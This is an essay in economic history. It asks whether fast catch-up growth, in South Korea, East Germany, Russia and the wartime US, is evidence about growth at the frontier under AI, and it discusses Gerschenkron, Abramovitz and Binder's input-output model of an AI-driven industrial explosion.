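Only the first premise comes from Gerschenkron, and it simplifies his view. He thought that borrowing was a main reason for the speed, but that latecomers also needed forced saving and institutions of their own making. Economists still dispute how much of East Asia's growth came from better methods rather than investment. The less latecomers' speed depended on borrowed knowledge, the less the lack of a template should slow a country at the frontier.

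The second premise is an addition, and Gerschenkron's work gives it little support. A template can clearly help, but in his propositions the countries with the most to borrow also put the most pressure on consumption and used the most coercion. Russia had several templates to choose from, but they did not prevent revolutions in 1905 and 1917. Gerschenkron blamed the 1917 revolution on the misery and shame of the war. Udaka preferred the explanation of the historian T. H. Von Laue, who thought that Russia's ambitions as a great power had exceeded its strength and that industrialisation could not have closed the gap in time.

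When Gerschenkron wrote about social stability, he mainly feared delay. He warned that when industrialisation comes very late, social tensions have time to grow dangerous. He had Russia in mind, and he wanted the poor countries of the 1950s to avoid the same outcome. Anyone who cited him to argue that rapid change is dangerous without a template would be leaving out this warning.

Gerschenkron did not discuss the third premise, since it concerns AI, but people who tested his theory reasoned in a similar way. Barsby left England out of the statistical tests because the theory was about followers and England was the pioneer. If the theory does not apply to the first country to build an industrial economy, it presumably does not apply to the first country to build an economy run largely by AI. The fourth premise is a general rule about evidence, not specific to economic history, so it applies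 equally to people who would take Britain's slow industrialisation as a guide to AI.

The latecomer argument weakens South Korea's boom as evidence about the speed of invention, but much less as evidence about the speed of construction. A person might doubt explosive growth because they think no country could build factories and power stations that quickly, or that nobody could invent new technology that quickly. The boom is evidence against the first doubt whether or not the designs came from abroad, since Koreans still had to do the building. It has almost no bearing on the second, because if South Korea could borrow the technology it needed, its boom was about equally likely whether or not invention at the frontier can speed up.

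The conclusion is also only that the catch-up cases are weak evidence about an AI transformation. The theory does not show that such a transformation must be slow because the leading countries are not backward. In the nineteenth century the leaders had little of the tension that Gerschenkron described, because people invented things about as slowly as they put them to use. If AI systems produced good designs much faster than firms could build them, the leading country would have plenty of that tension, though it would have no foreign factories to learn from.

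## The view that latecomers could not simply copy, and paid for speed

People who hold the third view doubt that foreign factories helped latecomers as much as the argument from Gerschenkron implies. Any government could send officials to visit them, and many bought the machines and hired the engineers, yet most poor countries stayed poor. The few that caught up had to improvise, and the speed of their growth caused hardship for their people.

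### What a country needs besides a template

In *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (1986), the economist Moses Abramovitz began with the argument that latecomers can grow fast because they gain more technical progress when they replace old equipment. A leading country that replaces a twenty-year-old machine, the best available when new, gains twenty years of progress. A country further behind gains fifty years if its machine is the same age but was already thirty years out of date when the factory bought it. These gains shrink as the country catches up.

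Abramovitz checked this idea against labour productivity figures for sixteen countries from 1870 to 1979. Over the whole period, the countries that started lowest tended to grow fastest. The rank correlation between starting level and growth was −0.97, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites. But the pattern was much weaker from 1870 to 1913 (−0.59) than from 1950 to 1979 (−0.92), partly because the Second World War had widened the gap with the United States and trade was freer afterwards. Abramovitz also thought that many countries before 1913 were not yet able to use the best available methods.

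Abramovitz called the missing ability "social capability", a term he took from Kazushi Ohkawa and Henry Rosovsky, economists who had studied Japan. It covers technical competence, which years of schooling roughly measure, and political, commercial and financial institutions. He was thinking mainly of experience in running large firms, and of banks and markets that could raise money for them. He wrote that a country's potential for fast growth is strong when it is "technologically backward but socially advanced".

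Social capability is a plausible idea, but Abramovitz admitted that "no one knows just what it means or how to measure it". He also pointed out that all sixteen of his countries had succeeded in industrialising, so they could not show how often others fail. If the only sign that a country has social capability is that it catches up, the term cannot explain why it caught up.

Schooling partly solves this problem, because researchers can measure it beforehand. *Catching Up and Falling Behind* (2012) models an economy in which foreign technology is open to everyone, but people have to build their skills at home. Depending on its policies and starting point, the economy either keeps pace with the frontier or stagnates at a minimal level of technology, however far the frontier advances. In *Technology and Economic Development*, Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026) use a similar notion, absorptive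 capacity, to study how firms in poorer countries adopt frontier techniques. Such models show how a country could stagnate even with the world's technology open to it, but they do not show that a lack of skills held back any particular country.

Abramovitz thought that countries acquire social capability partly by using new technology. A firm borrows a method, finds that its managers or contracts do not suit the method, changes them, and can then use the method more fully. Some methods also fit one country better than another. American industry before 1929 saved labour by using a lot of capital and raw materials, and it sold to a huge market of buyers with similar tastes. A small country with few minerals could not get the same results from the same machines. On this account, latecomers copied and invented at the same time, as they did with Gerschenkron's substitutes.

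### Copying the form without the function

A government can also copy an institution and get very little from it. In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) distinguish what an institution looks like (its form) from what it does (its function). They use "isomorphic mimicry", a term from the sociology of organisations, for copying the form of a successful foreign institution in a way that hides a lack of function.

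One of their cases is the budget system in Mozambique. After its civil war, the country revised its public finance laws and introduced an advanced computer system for moving government money. Mozambique scored higher than every African country except South Africa and Mauritius on the test that aid donors use to grade such systems. But it averaged a B for its laws and procedures and only a C for what officials did with them. The budget documents were exemplary, yet the government knew little about what happened to the money afterwards, because the offices that delivered services reported poorly or not at all. Ministry officials said that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed, and that the new one required management skills they lacked.

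The difference between a B and a C is modest, and money did move through Mozambique's government more efficiently than before. The paper gives a starker example from the Solomon Islands, where a foreign assistance mission spent millions of dollars on a modern courthouse. The courts used it twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing.

Pritchett and colleagues think this can go on for decades because an organisation can justify itself either by showing results or by pointing out that it follows international best practice. The second is easier if donors reward new laws and buildings. Donors and governments then give the new organisation work that is too hard for it, and it fails before its staff have had time to learn. Pritchett and colleagues call this "premature load bearing".

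Pritchett and colleagues showed how slowly some governments have improved by calculating how long each would need to match Singapore's. On a scale where Somalia scores 1 and Singapore 10, Myanmar scored 2.5 in 2008, sixty years after independence. It had gained at most 1.5 points since independence, or 0.025 a year, so at that rate it would need another 300 years to gain the remaining 7.5. The average for the fifteen weakest countries, across three such measures, was 672 years. These figures illustrate how slow past progress was, but they are poor forecasts because they assume steady progress, while catch-up has mostly involved long delays and sudden bursts.

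The paper's account of what countries can copy is more useful for a comparison with AI. Pritchett and colleagues accept that some solutions work everywhere, such as vaccines and the few known tools against hyperinflation. They think copying fails in politics, administration and law, and in services such as health and education, where very many people have to use their judgement face to face. Japan's experience fits this reasonably well. Its French reeling machines spread to other factories, but its Belgian-style central bank became part of a quite different financial system.

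If that is right, templates help least with the institutions people most need when work and incomes change quickly, such as courts, schools, clinics and welfare offices. A latecomer had to develop much of how these worked for itself.

### Russia and East Germany after 1989

The collapse of communism comes close to a test of how much having a template helps. Russia and East Germany could both study working market economies, but Russia had to build its own institutions, with foreign advice and loans, while East Germany was given West Germany's. According to *East Germany in from the Cold* (1991), on 1 July 1990 East Germany replaced its currency with the West German mark, and the two states harmonised their legal, tax and social insurance systems and removed all barriers to trade and movement between them. East Germany became part of the Federal Republic three months later. West German officials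 went east to help run the new offices, and according to Sinn's *Germany's Economic Unification* (2000), one in every three marks spent in the east came from the west.

Both economies collapsed anyway. The East German economic figures below come from Burda and Hunt (2001), *From Reunification to Economic Integration*, and the life expectancies from Kibele, Klüsener and Scholz (2015), *Regional Mortality Disparities in Germany*. The Russian figures come from IZA World of Labor's *The labor market in Russia, 2000–2017* and, for life expectancy, Brainerd and Cutler (2005), *Autopsy on an Empire*.

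| | East Germany | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Down about 30%, 1989–1992 | Down about 40%, 1991–1998 |
| Employment | Down 35%, 1989–1992 | Down 15%, 1991–1998 |
| Highest registered or surveyed unemployment | 19.5%, in 1997 and 1998 | 14%, in 1999 |
| Wages | From a third of the western level in mid-1990 to about three-quarters by 1996 | Down two-thirds in real terms over the 1990s |
| Men's life expectancy | 70.0 in 1988–89, 74.1 in 2000–02 | 64.2 in 1989, 57.6 in 1994 |
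| Women's life expectancy | 76.2 in 1988–89, 80.8 in 2000–02 | Down 3.3 years, 1989–1994 |

East Germany had far more help, yet it lost a much larger share of its jobs, partly because of how the help arrived. Hunt (2009), in *What Happened to the Blooming Landscapes?*, notes that many economists blame the decision to exchange the two currencies at one for one, which politicians made for political reasons and which overvalued the eastern currency. Hunt adds that the large wage rises won by trade unions surely contributed to the jump in unemployment. Neighbouring countries kept their own currencies, and their output fell less. Burda and Hunt's annual figures show falls of about 15% in the Czech Republic and 18% in Poland before growth returned.

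Russian firms, by contrast, kept most of their workers, but inflation reduced the value of their wages and many employers paid them months late. East Germans were more likely to lose their jobs, but they had help from western Germany to make up for the lost income. Consumption per person in the east rose from 43% of the western level in 1991 to 73% in 1998, and Burda and Hunt cite an estimate that 81% of easterners saw their incomes rise during the transition.

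This harmed people in the east partly by taking control away from them. A public trust called the Treuhand took over the state firms to sell or close them. According to the Duitsland Instituut, a Dutch centre for the study of Germany, only 1.5 million of the 4.1 million jobs in the trust's firms were left by the end of 1994, and polls at the time found that many people in the east felt West Germans were colonising the country.

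The most serious difference is in deaths. *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region* puts premature deaths among Russian men at 1,113 per 100,000 in 1990 and 1,875 in 1994, a rise of about two-thirds. Working-age people suffered most. The death rate for men aged 35 to 44 rose by 74% between 1989 and 1994, while infant mortality fell. Brainerd and Cutler found little sign that failing hospitals were to blame. In the Siberian city of Novosibirsk, for example, strokes became more common but no more likely to kill the patient. They thought alcohol and stress about the future were the most important causes, but left a large part of the rise unexplained.

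In East Germany, deaths among men rose briefly after 1990 before life expectancy began to catch up with the west. *Levelling up* attributes the catch-up to better living standards and money for hospitals. Older people gained most, because the western pension system greatly increased their incomes. By 2013, according to *The German East-West Mortality Difference*, the gap had almost closed for women and was 1.2 years for men.

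West German money may not explain all of this, because life expectancy also rose almost continuously in Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic after their reforms began, and they had no rich partner to absorb them. In Estonia and Latvia, by contrast, men's life expectancy fell by about four and a half years between 1989 and 1994. Some of Russia's rise in deaths also had an older cause. The Soviet government began restricting alcohol in 1985, which saved many lives for a time, and *Recent Mortality Trend Reversal in Russia* lists the abrupt end of that campaign among the events behind the later collapse in life expectancy.

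Direct transfer mainly protected East Germans' living standards. It did not save their jobs and probably destroyed some. Burda and Hunt also believe that imported institutions spared the east the disorder of Russia in the 1990s, which seems likely, though Poland avoided that disorder too. Advice helped much less. Poles and Russians could both get it and fared very differently, so the outcome must have depended largely on conditions inside each country. The German solution is also hard to repeat, because West Germany had about four times as many people as East Germany, and no country could have done the same for nearly 150 million Russians.

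### Compressed modernity in South Korea

Russia and East Germany were recovering from a collapse, but successful countries can also suffer serious harm. In *The Logic of Compressed Modernity* (2022), the sociologist Chang Kyung-Sup argues that South Korea's "miracle" left it with conflict between generations, overburdened families and an exceptionally high suicide rate.

Chang's theory has two parts, condensation and compression. Condensation means that a society goes through a change much faster than others did. South Korea industrialised in a few decades, and its cities took on Western buildings and institutions without the long contact through trade that usually comes first. Compression means that things from different periods and civilisations end up side by side and alter one another. A South Korean worker might have a job in an electronics firm, a vote in a young democracy and duties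 to parents and in-laws that come from a Confucian farming society, each with demands that the others were not designed for.

Families carry much of the strain. Chang argued in a 2025 lecture that the state put production first and left families to make up for weak public institutions (summarised by SNU Contemporary Korean Studies in *Compressed Modernity and Its Risks*, 2025). Relatives had to provide the care and security that welfare systems provide elsewhere, and parents took on the cost of preparing children for a fiercely competitive job market. In *East Asia’s Condensed Transition to Second Modernity*, Chang mentions "wild geese" fathers, who send their wives and children abroad for schooling and fly out to visit them.

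Chang thinks young people see these duties and fear taking them on. Many delay or avoid marriage, or have few children. They do not necessarily want independence for its own sake, so some end up outside the family with nothing secure to replace it.

South Korea's total fertility rate, the number of children an average woman would have at current birth rates, was 0.72 in 2023 and 0.75 in 2024, according to Statistics Korea. A population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself without immigration. Old people are also often poor. According to the OECD, 40% of South Koreans over 65 lived on less than half the median income in 2020, compared with an average of 14% across OECD countries.

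Work also became less secure. In *The Risk of Compressed Modernity*, Chang (2025) blames the financial crisis of 1997–98 partly on the government's hasty opening of the economy, and describes the later spread of casual and temporary jobs as unusually radical. He also lists environmental and physical hazards among the results of growing so fast. The worst building disaster of the period was the collapse of the Sampoong department store in Seoul in 1995, which killed 502 people.

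It is hard to say how much speed contributed to these harms, and its role probably differs from one to another. The link is clearest for poverty in old age. South Korea started its national pension only in 1988, and a worker needs decades of contributions to earn a full one. Many of the people who built the country's industries therefore retired with small pensions or none, and by then their children were less able or less willing to support them. If the same growth had taken a century, a pension system could have had time to mature.

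The link is weaker for births. Taiwan and Singapore also grew very fast, and women there have fewer than one child on average, which fits Chang's account. But the three societies also share other traits, such as intense competition in schools. Birth rates are also well below replacement in Italy, which industrialised earlier and more slowly. Speed may have made a common trend more extreme without causing it.

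Chang thinks these problems can be repaired, and argues that the strains of compressed modernity have also pushed South Koreans into reforms. The Korea Society's *Korea's Compressed Modernity and Its Risks* (2025) gives his view that the country's dynamism comes from the ways it has found to overcome those strains. After the financial crisis, for instance, the government began to guarantee poor households a minimum income. Reform can still reduce poverty among the old, although too late for those who have already died poor. It can do less about the effects of a low birth rate, because a country that raises the rate in 2040 will still be short of the people who were not born in the 2020s.

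### Opposite lessons for AI

This history gives two opposite reasons to revise the argument from Gerschenkron. The first is that latecomers improvised. If South Koreans had to invent much of what made them succeed, lacking a template is less of a handicap than that argument implies, and their success is better evidence about countries at the frontier. Those countries also start with more schooling and more experience of large organisations than South Korea had in 1960. But Abramovitz warned that schools and firms well suited to existing technology may adapt badly to new technology.

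The pessimistic lesson is that the prospects for leading countries in an AI transformation look worse than the latecomers' record suggests. East Germans had the most complete template any society has received, and a rich country paid for it, but more than a third of the jobs still disappeared in three years. South Koreans could see how older industrial countries ran pensions and inspected buildings, yet many still grew old in poverty or worked in unsafe places. Leading countries would face similar strains and would also have to find out which remedies work. This argument holds only if templates helped the latecomers, since otherwise leading countries would lose little by not having one.

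## The view that AI growth would repeat known methods on a larger scale

A leading country already has steelworks, power stations and car plants, so it doesn't need to study foreign ones as latecomers did. If AI allowed the country to build many more of them, along with machines to run them, it might grow very fast without inventing anything or copying anyone. People who take this view accept that catch-up growth and frontier growth have had different causes, but they doubt that the difference would still limit how fast a leading country could grow once machines could do the work.

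The most detailed version of this view is Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), asks what would happen if AI could do people's work at a competitive cost while all other technology stayed the same.

### A workforce that factories can build

Economists usually say that a rich country cannot grow for long just by adding machines. A bakery with ten bakers gains a lot from a second oven but nothing from a fiftieth, because nobody is free to tend it. Since the number of workers rises slowly, lasting growth in income per person has to come from better methods, and a country at the frontier has to invent them itself.

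Binder replies that this rule holds only while nobody can manufacture workers. If robots can tend ovens and build more robots, the bakery can add bakers along with ovens, so the fiftieth oven is as useful as the first.

Robots of this kind would need good control more than new hardware. Binder notes that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and argues that an AI able to do every desk job could also operate such machines. The robots would also be cheap. A $30,000 robot that replaces a worker paid $30 an hour earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work.

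Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Binder thinks they have little reason to invest more, because there would be no one to staff new factories. If robots could staff them, a country could put most of its output into expansion.

### How fast such an economy could expand

Binder estimates the speed from input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. They record what every industry buys from every other. An entry for aluminium smelting, for instance, might show how much electricity and ore went into each dollar's worth of aluminium. The latest detailed American tables cover 402 industries in 2017, and companion tables list each industry's buildings and equipment. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy described this way can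 grow if it puts all its output back into production.

A made-up economy with only two products, robots and machine tools, shows how the method works. Both products last forever, and making more of them requires using some of the existing ones for a year.

| Output in one year | Robots kept busy | Machine tools kept busy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 robots | 20 | 4 |
| 10 machine tools | 100 | 5 |

Suppose the economy starts with 1,000 robots and 80 machine tools. In one year, 200 of the robots and 40 of the tools make 1,000 new robots, and the other 800 robots and 40 tools make 80 new tools. The economy then has 2,000 robots and 160 tools, so it has doubled, and it can double again the next year.

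The economy can double every year only if it has 12.5 robots for each tool. An economy with 1,000 robots and 40 tools would be short of tools, and might have to spend its first year making only tools. If the 1,000 robots were people, growth would soon stop, because there would be nobody to use the extra tools.

Real industries also use up materials and wear out equipment. The full calculation therefore looks for the highest growth rate *g* that satisfies

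*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

where *x* is the list of every industry's output. *A* gives the materials used up per unit of output, *D* the equipment that needs replacing each year, and *B* the equipment that must be in place. In the two-product example *A* and *D* are zero and *g* is 1, or 100% a year.

Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), applies this to 398 American industries, with robots and data centres in place of their workers. Each row of the table below adds one cost to those in the rows above. The doubling times follow from Binder's growth rates.

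| Costs included | Doubling time, plants running today's hours | Doubling time, plants running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Materials and wear, with free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Poorer ores and dearer energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Construction delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Consumption, by a standard model of saving | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

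The headline result, that the economy would double about once a year, therefore assumes almost no consumption. With ordinary consumption and today's working hours, it would grow by about 26% a year, just short of the usual threshold for explosive growth. Binder expects people to save more than the standard model implies, because firms and countries that saved less would soon fall behind their rivals.

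The allowance for energy also looks generous. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy is several times larger, and burning coal on that scale would ruin the climate. A separate calculation for a grid of solar panels and batteries gives a doubling time of about a year and a half, not counting construction delays or consumption. It assumes four hours of battery storage, which Binder agreed was too little after a reader of the series questioned it.

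Other considerations point to faster growth. Binder found that the maximum growth rate for the American economy has more than halved since 1947, because firms replaced workers with expensive machinery. According to the third part of the series, if robot labour were cheap, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers could be a better choice than a 2017 mill with five workers and far more equipment. Combining the best methods from several decades, and dropping things that only human staff need, such as offices, reduces the doubling time to between four and eight months.

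A rougher estimate in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, also comes to about a year. American manufacturers produce roughly $1 of value a year for every $2 of buildings and equipment, so they would need about two years to produce as much value as their buildings and equipment are worth. Forethought expects AI management to shorten this. The agreement between the two estimates is only partial confirmation, since Binder was one of the people who suggested the approach.

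These figures don't describe the first few years, because the present economy resembles the one with too few machine tools. Machinery makes up 1.1% of American output, but would make up 17% in the fastest-growing economy. The second part of the series models the change and finds that electricity output, which Binder uses as a rough measure of the whole economy, would take about four years to double and about two more to double again. A doubling in four years is growth of 19% a year, so even on Binder's assumptions the boom would begin only a little faster than China's best single years of catch-up growth.

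### East Asia as a case of accumulation

The economist Phil Trammell thinks East Asia's long spells of catch-up growth near 10% were limited by how fast countries could accumulate capital, such as machines and buildings, rather than by technology. He thinks it much more likely than not that advanced enough AI would eventually push world growth above that rate.

Economists dispute this account of East Asia. If it is right, South Korea in 1970 and an automated United States would both have more technology available than they had yet built into factories, so their growth would depend on how fast they could build. Whether the technology came from abroad, as South Korea's did, or from a country's own engineers would matter much less. One difference is that South Korea had to find workers for its new plants, mostly on farms, while an automated United States could manufacture machines to do the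 work.

Trammell also warns that full automation might not show up in gross domestic product (GDP). GDP growth is an average of the growth rates of everything people buy, weighted by how much they spend on each. Suppose AI leads to new products, and people come to spend $66 of every $67 on them. If output of the old products then doubles every year while output of the new ones stays flat, GDP grows by 100% divided by 67, or about 1.5% a year, which is slower than the frontier's usual 2%.

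Trammell does not think this is a strong reason to expect slow growth. But it means GDP could be a poor signal for any policy that governments tie to economic data in advance. Binder avoids the problem by counting physical output and making no forecast of GDP.

A sector can become far more productive and still shrink to a small share of GDP, as farming did. Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, describes an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours with a single machine in 2018. As food became cheap, farming fell from about half of American GDP to a couple of per cent.

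### Spreading what the rich already have

Davidson's reply to Jones gives a reason to doubt that people would soon have enough of the goods that factories can make today. Some people already consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, while world output per person is about $10,000. If everyone consumed what those people do, output per person would rise a hundredfold without any new kind of product. At 30% growth a year, that would take about eighteen years.

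Davidson thought everyone in the world could live like a wealthy American without much new infrastructure, which is hard to believe. Eight billion people could not live in large houses and fly often without an enormous amount of building. Some of what the rich buy, such as beachfront land, is also scarce by nature, so more production cannot give it to everyone. Binder more cautiously estimates that physical output would have to grow more than tenfold before everyone could live this way.

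Either figure leaves plenty of room for growth in known goods. Jones objected that AI might not fix the bad government that holds poor countries back. Davidson answered that a shortage of skills also holds them back, and that AI could supply skills directly. Skilled people who move to poor countries usually earn high salaries there, which suggests that their skills remain productive even under worse governments.

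### American war production

The United States tried something close to this between 1940 and 1944, when the government directed companies to produce enormous quantities of goods they already knew how to make. The historian Christopher Tassava gives the output of several industries, with 1939 set at 100. The last column gives the average growth these figures imply.

| Industry | 1940 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | Annual growth, 1940–44 |
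|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions | 140 | 2,167 | 3,803 | 2,033 | 95% |
| Aircraft | 245 | 1,706 | 2,842 | 2,805 | 84% |
| Shipbuilding | 159 | 1,091 | 1,815 | 1,710 | 81% |
| Aluminium | 126 | 318 | 561 | 474 | 39% |
| Rubber | 109 | 152 | 202 | 206 | 17% |
| Steel | 131 | 190 | 202 | 197 | 11% |

Output of munitions, aircraft and ships nearly doubled each year on average, though it peaked in 1943 and fell in 1944. Total US output grew much more slowly, from $88.6 billion in 1939 to $135 billion in 1944 at constant prices. That is still almost 9% a year, so for five years the leading economy grew about as fast as South Korea and Taiwan did later, even though it had no richer country to copy.

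The US economy entered the wartime boom with a great deal of slack. Unemployment fell from 14.6% of the labour force in 1940 to 1.2% in 1944. Aircraft makers ran short first of factories and machine tools, then of materials, and finally of workers, and output levelled off after 1943. This supports Binder's claim that a shortage of workers normally ends such a boom.

Steel is less encouraging. In Binder's model, metal production doubles within months, but American steelmakers took four years to double their output, and they started from a depression with idle furnaces. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because the government wanted ships and bombs more than new steelworks. But the model also has a single planner who always puts each ton of metal to its best use. In the real war economy, car companies resisted switching to military work for fear of losing customers, and officials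 had no effective system for sharing out steel, aluminium and copper until late 1942.

Known methods also worked less well when people scaled them up in a hurry. Field (2023), in *The Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Between 1941 and 1948*, found that total factor productivity in manufacturing fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944. Growth in total factor productivity is the output growth that growth in capital and labour doesn't account for. The fall suggests that the boom came from adding people and machines, with no net gain from better methods, which is the kind of growth Binder has in mind. It also suggests that factories built in a rush produce less from the same inputs than the peacetime tables would predict.

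The difficulty arose partly because much of the knowledge existed only in people's heads. When Ford began to build the B-24 bomber, its engineers found drawings for only about 80% of the aircraft and had to redraw the whole set. An AI that took over a factory might face the same gaps, though it could pass on whatever it learned to every other factory at once.

The war can also help in judging how fast robot production might grow. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) compared it with more recent surges, such as drone production during the war in Ukraine. In the most comparable cases, a sudden rise in demand multiplied the yearly growth factor of output by 1.4 to 2.2. American fighter production, for example, went from growing 1.25-fold a year to growing 2.8-fold. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Denain and Rivière think that if demand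 surged at the end of 2027, yearly production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million by the end of 2030. That is broadly in line with Binder's model, which has more than 20 million robots in use after about four years.

### Wear, delays and missing parts

Depreciation is the easiest objection to answer because Binder already accounts for it. Equipment typically loses 10% to 20% of its value each year and buildings 2% to 4%. If a tenth of the robots and tools in the two-product economy wore out every year, the economy would grow by 90% a year instead of 100%. There would also be little reason to build very durable machines in a fast-growing economy, since a machine built to last thirty years would spend most of that time as a tiny part of a much larger economy.

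Construction time matters more, especially when growth is fast. Materials in a half-built factory produce nothing, and an economy that could otherwise double in ten months gives up a lot of growth during a long wait. In Binder's model, if building materials wait an average of two years before they are useful, the doubling time rises from about 0.9 years to 1.4. Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years, and Denain and Rivière estimate that new plants take two years or more in most Western countries. Delays of this length slow the boom considerably but don't prevent it.

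A more serious problem is that input-output tables describe averages. Electronics can be a small part of the total cost in these tables and still include a component that nobody can make quickly. Humanoid robots need precision gears at their joints, and Denain and Rivière estimate that current world output would supply only about 500,000 robots a year. They expect makers of these gears to expand fairly easily. Production of advanced computer chips could be harder to expand. When a reader raised this, Binder replied that chips were too small a share of the capital to hold the economy back, but admitted not having examined them in detail.

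### Work that machines cannot do

Some tasks may also resist automation. Binder replies that if people still have to do one task in twenty, those who used to do the other nineteen can switch to it, so output can grow twentyfold before workers run short. Binder expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then.

The answer depends heavily on the fraction of tasks that people still have to do. If it were half, the same arithmetic would allow only a doubling. This arithmetic also treats workers as interchangeable, although a lorry driver cannot quickly become a surgeon. Jones and Davidson each considered a related case, in which AI becomes infinitely productive at half of all tasks, and both found that income per person would rise by a limited amount. Jones calculated a rise of 50%. Davidson, who made a different assumption about how easily people switch between products, calculated that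 income would quadruple.

History suggests that growth depends heavily on automating new tasks. Charles Jones and Tonetti estimated that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, but had kept improving the machines they already used, they would have lost 87% of their growth in total factor productivity up to 2023. Binder's fast growth therefore requires AI that can do nearly all the work on a building site or factory floor, though it need not replace workers such as babysitters or singers, whom robot factories do not use.

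### Whether governments would allow it

Binder expects regulation to slow the boom but not stop it, because countries that refused the technology would fall behind those that allowed it, as Davidson also argued. American states would compete in the same way.

This is a guess about politics, and the input-output tables offer no evidence for it. Many poor countries still make little use of existing technology, which suggests that governments can tolerate being poorer than their neighbours for a long time. Binder's argument requires only one willing country, but that country would need access to chips and heavy industry, which limits the candidates. Someone who reposted Binder's interview with Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, commented that the calculations show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That seems fair, because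 the calculations remove one argument for slow growth, that the leading countries would first have to discover something new, but leave several practical ones in place.

### No known institutions for it

The argument also addresses only the speed of growth. In 2017, American engineers knew how to make steel and generate electricity, and robots could use their methods. But American institutions depended on most households earning wages, and no country has run a modern economy any other way.

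The war boom helped ordinary people partly because employers and the government needed them. Employers had to compete for workers, and wages rose by about 65% during the war. Union membership grew from 10.5 million in 1941 to 14.75 million in 1945. The government needed money as well as soldiers, so the number of people who owed federal income tax rose from 4 million in 1939 to 43 million in 1945, and employers began to deduct the tax from pay. Even so, some economists think civilian living standards stagnated or fell.

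An automated boom might begin in a similar way. Binder expects investors to outbid households for machinery and builders at first, which would raise the price of physical goods and might even draw more people into factories for a while. The resemblance would then end, because robots do not join unions or pay income tax, and an army of drones needs few soldiers. Binder compares the result to states funded by oil, whose rulers depend little on their people and often ignore them.

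Binder thinks that within about a decade of full automation, the same machines could give everyone the living standards of a wealthy American, and that politics would be the main obstacle. The first country to reach full automation would have to decide who owned the machines and how everyone else received an income. It would also need a way for citizens to keep political power once the state no longer needed their labour or taxes.

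## Whether catch-up was fast because of borrowed knowledge or added capital

In Trammell's account of East Asia, the speed of building set the speed of growth. Others think latecomers grew quickly mainly because they could use methods that richer countries had already worked out. Economists took up this dispute in the early 1990s. Its answer affects how much of East Asia's speed could carry over to a leading country, which can still build but has nobody to borrow from.

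### An equation for imitation

A widely used equation for imitation came out of research on education. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, started from American farmers. Farmers with more schooling took up new methods earlier, because they could follow the farm journals and tell promising ideas from bad ones. A farmer with little schooling did better to wait until a neighbour had succeeded. Nelson and Phelps thought the same was true of managers in general, and proposed that

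growth rate of *A* = *c* × (*T*/*A* − 1)

where *A* is the level of technology people actually use, and *T* is the level they would use if every new technique spread at once. The constant *c* is larger where people are better educated. In the original paper *T* stands for all the techniques available to innovators. Economists who apply the equation to countries often take *T* to be the productivity of the frontier and *A* that of a follower.

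Suppose *c* is 0.03 and the frontier grows by 2% a year.

| Follower's level relative to the frontier | *T*/*A* − 1 | Follower's growth |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 3 | 9% |
| Half | 1 | 3% |
| Three-fifths | 0.67 | 2% |
| Equal | 0 | 0% |

A follower that starts at a quarter of the frontier level grows by 9% a year at first. It takes about 25 years to reach half the frontier level, and by then its growth has slowed to 3%. At three-fifths, it grows as fast as the frontier, so the gap stops closing. If better schooling raised *c* to 0.06, the gap would stop closing at three-quarters instead. But however good its schools are, the follower's growth always ends up at the frontier's 2%.

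In the last row, imitation contributes nothing. A country at the frontier has to get all its growth from other sources, and the equation takes the frontier's own growth as given. If South Korea's boom came entirely from imitation, we could not use its speed to estimate how fast the United States could grow.

Nelson and Phelps called their models "excessively simple", and this one fails badly if *c* is the same everywhere, because a country at a thirtieth of the frontier level would then grow by 87% a year. The ten poorest countries of 1960 grew by an average of 1.7% a year up to 1988, according to *The Problem of Economic Development* (Parente, 1997). The equation can describe both South Korea and these countries only if *c* was many times larger in South Korea. Abramovitz's "social capability" is one name for whatever made it larger.

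### Why later starters doubled their incomes faster

The economists Stephen Parente and Edward Prescott found a pattern that the equation does predict. They recorded when each country first reached a tenth of 1985 American income per person, and how many years it then took to reach a fifth. Some of the earliest starters, in the nineteenth century, took around sixty years, or growth of 1.2% a year. Countries that started after the Second World War took far less time, some only about a decade, or 7% a year.

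All these countries doubled their income from the same starting point, so their initial poverty doesn't explain why some did it faster. Parente and Prescott thought the difference lay in how much technology was available. A country with that income was probably very close to the frontier 150 years ago, but would be far behind it today.

Parente points out that the standard model of growth, which is based on capital, also fits the shorter doubling times, so they do not settle the dispute. In this model, every country has the same technology, and poor countries are poor because they have few machines. As technology improves, a country with a given income is further below what it could produce, so it gains more from each new machine.

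Parente rejected the capital theory for a different reason: it cannot explain why some countries are so poor. The richest countries in the sample produced about thirty times as much per worker as the poorest. In the standard model, if capital earns a third of all income, a country's income falls only with the square root of the cost of investment. Making machines four times as expensive would halve a country's income, and making it thirty times poorer would require machines to cost 900 times as much. One study found that equipment in some countries cost about four times as much, relative to other goods, as in the United States. In another data set, the figure for investment goods in general is thirteen times, which would explain an income gap of less than four to one.

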